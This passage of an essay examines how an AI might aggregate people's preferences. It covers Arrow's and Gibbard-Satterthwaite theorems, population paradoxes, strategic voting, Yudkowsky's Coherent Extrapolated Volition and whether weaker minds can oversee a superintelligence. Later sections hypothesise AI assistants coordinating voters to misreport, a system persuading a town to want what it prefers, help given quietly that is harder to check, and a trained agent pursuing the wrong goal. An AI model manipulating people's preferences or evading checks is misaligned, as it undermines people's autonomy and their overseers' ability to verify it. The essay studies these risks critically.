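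Wei Dai replied that few people think rankings are the main obstacle. Economists already work with utility functions, but the units are arbitrary, and there is no obvious way to choose them for each person before adding up the utilities. An agent might happen to store its preferences in a particular unit, but Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to aggregate on that basis. Muehlhauser answered that he didn't know how to solve this problem and that it was beyond the scope of his post.

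I think Dai's objection is right, and better brain scans would not answer it. Suppose Ines's neurons fire twice as fast as Ruth's whenever either wants something. Ines might want everything twice as much, or her neurons might just fire faster. Measurements could favor one reading if firing rates tracked something we already accept as a sign of how much a benefit matters, such as how much pain a person would endure to get it. But then we would be comparing people by that sign, and would still need a reason to trust it.

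A later post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), argued that Arrow's theorem might still be one of the strongest objections to the proposal. It cited a 1977 proof by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler that extends Arrow's impossibility result to utilities, provided that small changes in preferences must not cause jumps in the result. Qiaochu Yuan pointed out in the comments that this proof treats a utility function and a rescaled copy of it as equivalent. If designers fix everyone's scale in advance, the proof doesn't apply. If they instead rescale each person's utilities to fit a standard range, their method has the same defect as variance normalization.

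These theorems show that the designers of an AI that aggregates preferences must either choose a common scale or accept some defect, such as results that depend on which options are on the list. They don't show that aggregation is impossible. Another commenter noted that a rule can violate Arrow's conditions without causing a disaster.

### When the population can change

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed group of people, but many policies affect who will exist. Eckersley thinks that an AI may be able to avoid Arrow's theorem by comparing people's preferences, but that impossibility theorems about populations are harder to escape (*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*). One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four judgments that each seem reasonable cannot all hold. We can illustrate it with numbers, where a welfare of 100 is an excellent life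 and 1 is a life barely worth living.

| Population | Why it seems at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | |
| The same people at 101, plus a million at 1 | The original people gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| 1,001,000 people at 2 | Welfare is equal, and the total is higher |
| 1,001,000 people at 3 | Everyone is better off |

The last population must then be better than the first. But many people also think that a thousand excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. No consistent ranking can satisfy all four judgments.

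Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about their objectives. A system could leave at least two of the four comparisons undecided. Leaving only one undecided would not work, because the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the system could give each judgment a probability. At least one of the four must be wrong, so their chances of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one has a chance of 25 per cent or more.

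An uncertain system still has to act. It could do nothing, ask for human supervision or choose at random, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Some philosophers prefer to reject one of the judgments. For example, a utilitarian who adds up welfare gets a consistent ranking by accepting that enough lives at a welfare level of 3 are better than a thousand at 100. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but anyone who builds it into an AI is deciding a moral question on which people deeply disagree. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because a system trained to give a complete ranking must still violate at least one of the judgments.

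### Who counts, how to measure, how to combine

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't leave such questions to the people whose values they aggregate. He describes three decisions that designers have to make before any aggregation can start.

*Standing* is the question of who counts. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and most elections exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, but nobody can ask them what they want. Animals have interests but can't describe them to us. If AI systems count, somebody could make enough copies of one to outvote everyone else.

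*Measurement* is the problem of finding out what someone values. An environmentalist who drives fast may say that people should save fuel, so an AI car would infer different values from her answers than from her driving. Baum cites a review of 41 attempts to measure how much people discount the future, with results ranging from −6 per cent a year to infinity. At −6 per cent, a benefit of 100 units ten years from now counts as about 186 units today, while at an infinite rate it counts as nothing.

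*Aggregation* is the question of how to combine the measured values. Designers have to choose a rule and a scale, and also decide how to treat people who refuse to trade off a value at all. If one person thinks heavy pollution is always wrong and another thinks restricting how people drive is always wrong, no total can be calculated when both views have infinite strength, but any finite strength misrepresents them.

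If an AI works these questions out by asking people, the answer can depend on whom it asks. Suppose a town of 70 adults and 30 teenagers votes on whether teenagers should vote. Thirty adults and all the teenagers are in favour. If only adults vote, the proposal fails by 40 to 30, and if everyone votes, it passes by 60 to 40. Either electorate would vote to stay as it is, so somebody has to choose the first one in some other way.

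Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they replace individual ratings with a list of written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict.

Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic about social choice. They expect that consulting a wide range of people in a principled way will make AI systems fairer, better informed and more widely accepted. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, side with Seth Baum, arguing that aggregating people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, where they may be harder to see. I don't think these positions are far apart in practice, because a good procedure can greatly reduce how much designers impose their own views, but not to zero.

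It also matters how often reasonable designs would disagree. Baum accepts that the aggregation method is irrelevant when everyone's measured values agree. Even when people disagree, different rules often pick the same option. In the existing data sets that Moore and colleagues checked, the utilitarian sum and the Nash product nearly always did. If most decisions are like that, designers could often act without settling which rule is best, and focus on the cases where the rules conflict.

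The data sets are less reassuring about standing, meaning whose interests count. They compare two ways of combining the same people's interests, so they can't show what would happen if other beings counted too. For example, every plausible rule might approve a new factory farm if only humans count but reject it if the animals count too.

### Misreporting

Voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the election with 23 voters, C wins the Borda count if everyone is honest. But if two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A pretend to rank C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24. No voter has changed how they order B and C, so this also shows that the Borda count violates independence. Under instant-runoff voting, A wins if everyone is honest. If two of the same nine voters pretend that C is their favourite, B is eliminated first and C wins, and all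 nine prefer C to A.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Suppose a rule picks a single winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may have any rankings. Then either the rule has a dictator, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

Exceptions exist outside those assumptions. With two options, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote. Lying also doesn't help under the median rule for the height of the fence, because exaggerating can only push the median away from what you want. Nor does it help when the rule is to pick a random voter's favourite, but that rule can choose an option that nearly everyone hates.

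Asking for utilities instead of rankings gives people more room to exaggerate. If Ruth said the playground was worth 60 to her instead of 6, its total would rise from 13 to 67, above the workshop's 17. One remedy is to charge each person for the loss their participation causes others. If Ines is honest, she changes the outcome from the playground to the workshop, which costs Ruth and Tomas 5 units each, so she pays 10. That leaves her with 5 units, compared with 1 from the playground. If Ruth lied to get the playground, she would gain 5 units but pay 9 for what Tomas and Ines lose. This works only if people can pay in the same units as their utilities. In practice those units are money, so a rich neighbour would count for more.

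### Can difficult calculations protect an election?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested another defence in 1989. If finding a successful lie is NP-hard, voters may not be able to find one even when it exists. Later researchers proved that manipulation is NP-hard under many voting rules. Instant-runoff voting is one of the few where it is NP-hard even for a single voter.

Manipulating an election can be NP-hard in the worst case, but most elections are much easier to manipulate. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites experiments by Toby Walsh in which manipulating instant-runoff elections was easy, and concludes that computational hardness is an ineffective barrier in many settings. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, with three options and any reasonable rule,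 a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ballot has a non-negligible chance of gaining from it. It also notes that a single voter's search for a beneficial false ballot can't be hard when the number of options is fixed. With five options there are only 120 possible ballots, and a program that knows how the others will vote can try them all.

*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defended the study of worst cases partly on the grounds that the manipulators might be software agents, with neither human intuition nor the ability to solve NP-hard problems. That was a reasonable description of software in 2008, but current AI systems are good at guessing which of many possibilities are worth trying. They still can't solve every NP-hard problem quickly, but a manipulator only has to find a lie that works in the election at hand.

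Abundant machine reasoning also helps manipulators with two practical problems. They have to predict how others will vote, which models of voters can forecast, and they often have to coordinate. In the Borda election, two or three of the nine voters can make B win by ranking C last. If all nine do it, A wins with 29 points, the worst result for all of them. People acting separately could easily make this mistake, but AI assistants that shared information could tell exactly two of them to lie.

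Unlimited computing power would remove any defence that relies on it being hard to compute how to cheat. Faster computers make it easier to find the right winner under a complicated rule, but they also help voters work out how to cheat.

### Would reading preferences directly solve the problem?

If an aggregator could read people's preferences from their brains, or infer them from more behaviour than anyone could fake, lying on a ballot would be pointless. People could still gain by changing what they actually want.

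A commenter on Muehlhauser's post imagined someone who modifies her own mind so that all her utilities are a hundred times larger. She would make the same choices, but an aggregator that added the raw numbers would give her a hundred times as much influence. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same total prevents this, but it rewards people for becoming single-minded. The playground narrowly won when we rescaled each neighbour's utilities to sum to 1. If Ines trained herself to care only about the workshop, it would win instead, with 1.17 to the playground's 1, and an accurate reading of her brain would confirm that she cares about nothing else.

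Reading preferences also requires deciding which ones to read. In a reply to Muehlhauser, Scott Alexander worried that the signals in question might represent "wanting", whereas an AI should act on something closer to "approving". Someone trying to quit smoking wants a cigarette but disapproves of wanting it, and a perfect scanner would detect both.

Finally, people can change the result by changing whose values are counted, instead of changing their own values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives the extreme case of someone who kills everyone with rival values, so that an AI that aggregates the values of living people counts only supporters. Less violent methods include forcing a minority to assimilate, or counting only the values of one's allies.

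Designers could use the preferences people had on some past date, which would remove the incentive to change those preferences afterwards. But this would ignore everyone born later, and the new views of people who had changed their minds for good reasons. Education and honest argument also change people's values, and most of us want an aggregator to respect those changes. Baum argues that designers therefore need a separate ethical standard for telling good influences from bad ones. They can't get it from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps to determine what those values are.

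## Could a superintelligent system weigh everyone's preferences well?

R. M. Hare's imaginary archangel can weigh everyone's preferences because he knows everything and never reasons badly. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, would come much closer to him than people do. But its designers would first have to decide which preferences it should weigh and what it should do when they conflict. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, as far as those wishes agree.

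### What the system would extrapolate

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and still hands him box A has followed his instruction without giving him what he wants. Fred's extrapolated preference is what he would choose if he knew better, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition".

The system would use a model of each person's mind to predict how their wishes would develop under four changes. People would learn the relevant facts, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would think faster and better. They would become more like the people they wish they were, so if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he hated nobody, his desire to kill Steve would disappear. And they would grow up further together, influencing each other as they do in real life.

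Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust such predictions. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the system can predict only a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated preference to your present self. Fred would accept the truth about the boxes at once, so the distance is short. If it were long, he would not be able to understand the preference.

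The distance between us and our remote future selves should weaken their preferences as reasons to act more than as reasons to hold back. If those future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that may justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it doesn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today.

The system would consider how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose each person's wish counts in proportion to its strength and its clarity, each scored from 0 to 1. In a group of 100, sixty people with a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5 contribute 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6, while ten people with 0.9 on both contribute 10 ×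 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. This is a utilitarian sum with a discount for confusion, so it needs a common scale for strength, which the proposal doesn't supply. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than pushing one through, so a determined minority could more easily prevent a specific future than bring one about.

If spread and muddle are too high, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. Suppose acting on a guess does 10 units of good if right and 100 units of harm if wrong, while waiting does 1 unit of harm. Guessing is then better only if the system is more than 90 per cent sure. Yudkowsky accepts that the system might find nothing that humanity as a whole can be said to want, and that it should then fail visibly instead of inventing an answer.

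### A rough first version

Nobody could write ideal rules for all this in advance, so Yudkowsky asked only for a satisfactory first version, the "initial dynamic". Its main task would be to work out what people would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating preferences, a constitution, or no AI at all. For example, if the first version counted only humans but better-informed people would want to include chimpanzees, the second version would include them.

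This works only if the first version doesn't make its own mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky rejected granting each individual their own extrapolated wishes because people would then have no collective way to revise the rules for how individuals interact. People could move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back. By the end of the essay, he had decided that even his rules about how much agreement an action needs should stay out of the first version if they would make that version hard to replace.

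The starting point can still shape the result. In the town that voted on whether teenagers should vote, the electorate would have chosen to stay as it was whether or not it already included teenagers. Similarly, two different initial versions of the system could each approve of itself. Yudkowsky hoped that any reasonable starting point would lead to a good result. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, because trying sixteen versions until one gave a result they liked would amount to choosing the result themselves.

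### Which steps more intelligence would improve

A superintelligence could probably model people much better than current systems do. In the study by Park and colleagues, even the best simulations matched people's answers less closely than people matched their own answers two weeks later. The system might not need accurate models of individuals. Yudkowsky imagines one that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support some measure, which could be enough for emergency help that nearly everyone would welcome. But researchers could not check predictions of what people would want if they were wiser against real answers, as they can with predicted survey answers.

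Better forecasts would also help, although chaotic systems such as the weather would still limit how far ahead anyone could predict. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add an old argument from economics against central planning. A planner who wants to maximize everyone's satisfaction has to infer their preferences, coordinate all production and plan under uncertainty, which is computationally intractable. Markets and other decentralized arrangements can sometimes do the same work with exponentially less computation. A sensible superintelligence might therefore set general rules and leave most decisions to the people affected. Yudkowsky similarly expected a small set of rules that people could learn, and no attempt to optimize every detail of their lives.

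The largest gains might come from options that nobody has thought of. So far the three neighbours have had to choose between a playground, a garden and a workshop. A clever architect might propose a workshop with a playground on its roof, where the children would be away from the road.

| | Playground | Garden | Workshop | Workshop with rooftop playground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
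| Tomas | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Ines | 1 | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 3 | **8** |
| Sum of utilities | 13 | 14 | 17 | **27** |
| Nash product | 36 | 100 | 15 | **637** |

Previously, the best project depended on which rule the neighbours used. The new design wins under all three rules in the table and under majority voting, so the neighbours no longer have to decide which rule is right, or even agree on a precise common scale.

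Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how people might use the resources of space after advanced AI arrives, calls such combinations "hybrid goods". If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they might build one society whose members have both. People could also divide resources by what each group values. A group with conventional hopes for the future might take the Milky Way, and a group that wants as much happiness as possible might take all the other galaxies within reach. According to the essay, superintelligent delegates would probably find many more such deals than people could, with little effort. But there are far fewer deals to find when two groups each want all the resources for a different, very specific purpose. Two religious groups that agree on the supreme importance of worship may have little to trade if each wants everything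 devoted to its own god.

### What AI proofs and P versus NP tell us about search

Recent mathematical proofs show how much AI search has improved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity that can count the ways to match n people with n jobs so that everyone gets a job they can do. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that complexity theorists had long treated this as a warm-up for the P versus NP question. Shortly before, Anthropic had released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory.

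Finding a proof is like finding a good committee or budget, because there are far too many candidates to list but a computer can quickly check any one of them. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, yet AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. So the hardness theorems don't show that a superintelligence would fail to find excellent compromises in the cases that arise in practice.

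The analogy is weak in one respect, because no program can check whether a compromise is good the way a proof checker can definitively check each step of a proof. The closest substitute is to describe the proposal to the people it affects and ask them. This works for a rooftop playground, which Ruth can picture, but it would not work for an arrangement she can't understand.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve fast, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check fast. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether every problem in NP is also in P. A researcher at Oxford thinks settling it will take new methods, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report on two proofs that VP≠VNP.

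If P equals NP and somebody finds a practical method, a computer could always find the Kemeny ranking or the smallest acceptable committee quickly. It could also find Dodgson and Young winners quickly, because a fast program could replace the oracle that answers NP questions instantly. Voters could just as quickly find ways to get a better result by misreporting their preferences. But a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use. If its running time grew as the hundredth power of the number of options, doubling that number would multiply the time by more than 10³⁰. Planning under uncertainty might still be hard, since PSPACE could contain problems harder than those in NP.

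Most complexity theorists expect that P differs from NP, and a proof of this would change little in practice. It would confirm that even a superintelligence has no fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem. But typical cases would be no harder than before, and laptops already find exact Kemeny rankings for nearly all the real elections that researchers have tried. Settling whether P equals NP, either way, wouldn't show how strongly people feel when they have reported only rankings, or help to choose between the utilitarian sum and the Nash product.

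### Idealized people may still disagree

Yudkowsky hoped that people's wishes would become more similar as they learned and reflected. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) considers the case where they don't. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what a community of rational, well-informed and impartial advisors would prefer. If the advisors could rank the options in any way, Adler finds that only one rule for combining their rankings meets a short list of conditions when there are more than two options. The conditions include respecting unanimous preferences, giving all advisors equal weight, and comparing any two options only by how the advisors rank those two.

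Under this rule, the Unanimity Rule, x is better than y only if every advisor considers x at least as good and at least one considers it better. If even one advisor dissents, the rule doesn't rank the pair. The rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it doesn't have to rank every pair, but it will often leave pairs unranked. If we treat the three neighbours as advisors, it places none of the original three projects above another. It does place the rooftop design above the playground and the garden, but it can't rank the design against the plain workshop, because Ines prefers the workshop. With eight billion advisors, if each had just a one-in-a-million chance of dissenting on some question, we would expect about 8,000 dissenters.

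Yudkowsky's proposal can avoid this result because it counts how strongly people feel, which Adler's conditions exclude. But counting strength of feeling makes the proposal depend on the common scale again.

Forethought argues that serious disagreement is likely to survive reflection. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any goal, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do once they had plenty of all three. Their views may also diverge as they reflect further, just as people who set off from the same spot in different directions get farther apart as they walk. Even two people who both want to maximize happiness might disagree about which of the vast number of possible experiences are best. They might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how far to let an argument take them from their first intuitions.

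If there is an objectively correct morality, people might all come to believe it, but Forethought warns that it could seem so alien to them that they would choose not to act on it. If there is no such morality, people with different starting points have no particular reason to converge.

Yudkowsky gave some reasons for more optimism. Many disagreements rest on factual errors, bad reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. He thought people might therefore agree on a limited set of emergency measures, even if they never agreed on an ideal future. I find this plausible for something like preventing a pandemic, but much less so for deciding what to do with the galaxies.

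When people can't agree, the system is supposed to leave the choice open. But delay also benefits some people and harms others. As long as the neighbours can't agree, the plot stays empty and Ines has no workshop.

Trade is another response to disagreement, since it can satisfy people who never come to want the same things. But people who bargain better can also threaten more effectively. For example, someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover makes concessions. Forethought points out that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness.

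### Preferences may be unfinished

The proposals so far assume that people already have preferences for the system to find and improve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct many of their preferences when they need them, out of values such as honesty, beauty and health. Sometimes those values don't determine a preference. A person who must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom may have no preference for the system to find, however much computing power it has.

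Preferences can also be a poor guide to what people value overall. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. The developer can learn from this what would entertain them, but the same users might oppose the model once they considered the authors' rights. Adding up their answers would then miss what they think all things considered.

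Extrapolation deals with part of this objection. Yudkowsky wanted the system to model how people think and argue about morality, not just record their conclusions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences can improve with information and reflection. But people's preferences also change through habit, deliberate commitment to a new way of life, or adaptation to oppressive conditions. Someone who takes up the violin may come to care about music more than anything else. The later preference isn't obviously better informed than the earlier one, so the instruction to use informed preferences doesn't determine which of the two to serve.

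Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather give AI systems norms than have one system maximize everyone's satisfaction. People would negotiate different norms for different roles, so that a self-driving car follows the rules of the road and an assistant helps its user without harming others. This takes much less computation, doesn't require everyone to agree on a single scale of value, and avoids concentrating enormous power in one system. Negotiations may fail, but where a system affects only its owner, they think little is lost if each party goes its own way. Disagreement is more dangerous when systems harm outsiders. Someone must then decide whose objections prevail, which is a smaller version of the aggregation problem.

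### The system may change what people want

A system that serves people for years will influence them, and changing a preference may be easier than satisfying it. Suppose the residents of a town want a forest that would give them 10 units of satisfaction. The system could plant the forest, or it could gradually persuade them to want a car park that would then give them 12. The forest is better by the residents' current preferences, but the car park is better by the preferences they would have after being persuaded.

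Telling the system to serve current preferences doesn't fully solve this, because those preferences become outdated and the system still has reasons to influence future ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider treating each person as a series of selves at different times and adding up what all the selves want. Someone would have to choose how much weight each self gets, and a system that could create new preferences would be choosing some of the selves. They conclude that designers need to distinguish legitimate changes in preferences from illegitimate ones, but have no obvious way to do so.

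The system could compare the town with what its residents would have come to want if left alone, but it is hard to say what "left alone" would mean once AI systems advise people on most decisions. Even honest advice influences what people come to want. Yudkowsky feared that people would stop developing their own philosophies if the system argued with them or displayed its reasoning, so he suggested that it help quietly. Quiet help might protect people's independence, but it would also make the system harder to check.

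### Detailed simulations might be people

To predict what someone would conclude after years of reflection, a system might simulate them so closely that the simulation had experiences. The simulation would then have interests of its own, and switching it off might be morally wrong.

Forethought expects that every person could eventually run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought. If eight billion people each ran a billion simulations of a million years, the total would be 8 × 10²⁴ years, a million billion times as much as humanity lives through in a year. If these simulations were conscious, finding out what people want could matter far more than anything people wanted.

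Yudkowsky would require that the simulations not be conscious. We can often predict what a friend will say without creating a second conscious person in our heads, and much cruder models may be enough to predict opinion across a population. He acknowledged that the restriction might bias the results or prevent some predictions. The designers would also need a test for consciousness before starting the system. People disagree about what makes a simulation conscious, so the designers would have to settle a question they might have wanted to leave to the extrapolation.

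### Can weaker minds check the result?

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before the system started and could only approve the outcome or switch the system off. But he saw that the judge might reject a future because it was morally better than the present, just as an American from 1800 might have been horrified to see interracial marriage in the year 2000.

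Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers an intelligence so far above ours that we could not understand what we saw it doing. It imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. A fungus then threatens the colonies. If the humans may only give the ants information, they can't help, because they can't explain infectious disease to an ant. If they may take only actions that ants recognize, they can lead infected ants away but can't develop an antifungal drug. Both rules keep the humans under the ants' control, but they also prevent most of the help the humans could give.

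In Conitzer's last scenario, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, and engineers start building the spaceships. The Council's members disagree about this and have given up on asking the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council simply maximized the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

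This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's proposal because, by definition, people can't recognize long-distance preferences as their own. His caution about acting on these preferences helps, but it also means giving up any benefits a superintelligence could provide only by acting on them. Conitzer mentions that some people may be willing to accept that loss.

The gap may also be smaller than the one between humans and ants. We can learn from explanations and build tools to check what we can't follow ourselves. Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture came with code that lets a computer check the reasoning, so a much simpler program can catch Claude's errors. Patients who don't understand a drug can still see whether it works. Such checks suit precise questions and reversible choices. They are less useful for a permanent decision about the distant future, where there is no track record and nobody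 can define a correct answer exactly.

Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence might be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't think this is a reason to give up. When computer scientists learn that a problem is NP-complete, they look for methods that solve it reasonably well, and he hopes that long reflection and help from less powerful AI could serve as such methods for alignment.

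### Being able to weigh preferences and being disposed to

A system that knows exactly what people want can use that to help or manipulate them. Greater intelligence makes it better at both, so even if a system can weigh preferences well, we still know little about whether it will act on the result. Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good goal was an easier part of building a safe AI than designing a framework for the goal that wouldn't automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. However, his essay deals almost entirely with choosing the goal.

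Developers try to give models good dispositions through training, but they can train and test the models in only some situations. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. Its skill carried over to the new situation without the goal its trainers intended. The agent was much simpler than a modern language model, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

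Conitzer illustrates how greater ability could make this worse. In one of his scenarios, humans have learned to feel satisfaction when they kill an anteater that threatens an ant colony. A less capable servant with the same motive would just defend the colony, but the humans build enormous anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants so they can keep killing anteaters.

The human judgments used to train today's language models are also too narrow to teach a system to weigh everyone's preferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raters mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the user's instructions, and reward models trained on such judgments are unlikely to generalize to other contexts. They think this training is better described as teaching a model the norms of a good assistant. A model that learned those norms perfectly would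 help its user within limits, but it would not have learned from them to give the user's wishes the same weight as everyone else's, and the company that sells it may not want to teach it that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer able to build an impartial superintelligence would do so, because developers need investors and answer to national governments, and both favor their own interests over those of the rest of humanity.
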